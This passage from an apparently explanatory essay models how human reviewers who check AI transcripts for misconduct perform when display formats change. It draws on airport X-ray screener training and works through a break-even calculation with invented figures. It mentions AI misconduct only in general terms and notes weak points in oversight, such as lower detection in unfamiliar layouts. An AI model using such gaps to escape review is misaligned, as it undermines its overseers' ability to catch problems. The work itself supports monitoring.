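These rules vary the threats and their orientation, but they don't require practice with a different kind of X-ray display. They are a precedent for half of the mixed policy, regular practice on known cases. The other half, practice with a different format, is still a problem for airports. ECAC's *Training task force addresses emerging training challenges and sets 2026 priorities* (2026), a notice from the European Civil Aviation Conference, lists the transition of screeners to new techniques among the current challenges.

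It's hard to say how many hours would be enough. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) cites a study that followed 5,717 screeners for four years. Computer training improved their detection a lot until about 50 hours, and less after that. A screener who did only the legal minimum would take just over four years to reach 50 hours. But those screeners were learning what threats look like, so a reviewer who already knows what misconduct looks like and only has to learn where a new viewer displays it should need much less time.

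### Known logs in two layouts

An AI safety team could build its own version of TIP and also use it to measure how much an unfamiliar format worsens reviewers' performance. The team could start with old logs that experienced people have already checked, some with misconduct and some without. Software would slip these into the reviewers' queues and choose at random whether each log appears in the usual list or in the tree layout. After each decision, and before anyone raises a real alarm, the reviewer would learn that the log was a test and see the right answer.

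Including harmless logs lets the team calculate sensitivity and the response threshold separately for each layout. The other logs should cover many kinds of misconduct, given what happened to the students who saw only inserted Ts.

The team would need about 200 problem logs in each layout to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop in detection from 90% in the usual layout to 80% in the other. Ten reviewers would just reach that number in a year if each judged 40 problem logs, half in each layout. Detecting a difference of four points would take about 1,000 problem logs per layout. So the team could detect a serious loss across the whole group within a year, but it couldn't say much about any one reviewer.

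If only test logs appear as trees, reviewers will know that every tree is a test and will probably take extra care. European Union rules forbid any sign that a projected threat is coming, for a similar reason. The team could hide the tests by showing some real logs as trees too, but then it would be rotating layouts on real cases. Otherwise, the results will reflect reviewers at their most alert, and the loss in ordinary work may be larger.

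Reviewers can also recognize an old log by an outdated model name or a case that everyone in the office remembers. The team would have to change such details and retire logs that had become well known.

### When rotation pays for itself

Whether rotation is worth its cost depends mainly on how likely a forced change is. The following figures are all invented.

Suppose a team receives 1,000 problem transcripts a year and shows 10% of them to reviewers in a second format, where their detection rate is four percentage points lower. Rotation would therefore make reviewers miss 4 more problem transcripts a year (100 × 0.04).

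Each year, the team has a 0.5 probability of being forced to change its format. Reviewers would see 200 problem transcripts before getting used to the new one. On those transcripts, their detection rate would fall by 10 percentage points without practice, but by only 3 with it. Rotation therefore prevents 14 misses if the change happens (200 × 0.07), or 7 a year on average. Overall, the team misses 3 fewer problems a year.

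The break-even probability is the point where the costs and savings are equal:

break-even probability = extra misses from rotation ÷ misses saved if the change happens = 4 ÷ 14 ≈ 0.29

Rotation reduces total misses only if forced changes happen more often than about once every three and a half years. If the yearly probability of a forced change is 0.2, rotation would prevent an average of 2.8 misses a year but cause 4.

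Changing one assumption at a time moves the break-even point a long way:

| Changed assumption | Extra misses from rotation | Misses saved if the change happens | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 0.29 |
| 20% of transcripts appear in the second format | 8 | 14 | 0.57 |
| Detection is only 1 point lower in the second format | 1 | 14 | 0.07 |
| The change affects 100 problem transcripts | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
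| The change affects 400 problem transcripts | 4 | 28 | 0.14 |
| Practice cuts the loss from 10 points to 6 | 4 | 8 | 0.50 |
| The loss without practice is 5 points, and practice cuts it to 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.00 |

The assumptions aren't independent. If a team showed more transcripts in the second format, its reviewers would get more practice with it, so the loss after a forced change might also be smaller.

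The estimated number of affected transcripts depends on a guess about how fast reviewers adapt. At 1,000 problem transcripts a year, an estimate of 200 assumes they take about ten weeks. If they got used to a new layout in less than three weeks, the change would affect fewer than 57 problem transcripts, and rotation would do more harm than good even if a change were certain. The baggage screeners showed no clear loss after less than an hour of practice, so three weeks may be more than enough.

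The calculation also assumes that practice in the second format helps with whatever format comes next. That is reasonable if the team knows what the new format will be, because it can rotate that format in. If the team doesn't know, the faulty mice are a reason to doubt the assumption. Suppose practice helps only when the new format is the one reviewers practised, and the chance of that is one in two. The average saving then halves, and the break-even probability doubles to 0.57.

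The second format may turn out to be better than the first, as the anatomical order was for students reading ECGs. In that case, rotation doesn't reduce accuracy, and the team should consider switching to the second format permanently.

Time could matter more than any of this. If transcripts take 10% longer to read in the second format, and 10% of the workload is in that format, the whole workload takes 1% longer. A team with no spare hours would leave about 10 problem transcripts unread, and at 90% detection it would have caught 9 of them. That raises the cost of rotation from 4 misses to 13 and the break-even probability to about 0.93. (Practice should also make reviewers faster after a forced change, which would win some of this back.)

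The mixed policy avoids mistakes on real transcripts but has the same problem with time. Twelve hours of practice a year, the European minimum for screeners who don't train on the job, is about 0.7% of a full-time working year of 1,700 hours. If the team didn't add hours to make up for it, reviewers would leave 7 problem transcripts unread, about 6 of which they would have caught. Those 6 misses are more than the 4 from rotation in the original calculation. Six hours of practice would cause about 3 misses. If the employer paid for extra hours instead, practice would cause none.

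A team can also make forced changes less likely by storing one record with several views. Reviewers can then keep their old layout when a new one arrives, unless an outside change, such as a regulator's template, forces them to switch. For such a team, the best choice is probably a fixed layout that it has tested against alternatives, plus a small number of known logs in a second view. Rotating real cases is hard to justify unless the team expects a particular new format within the next year or two.
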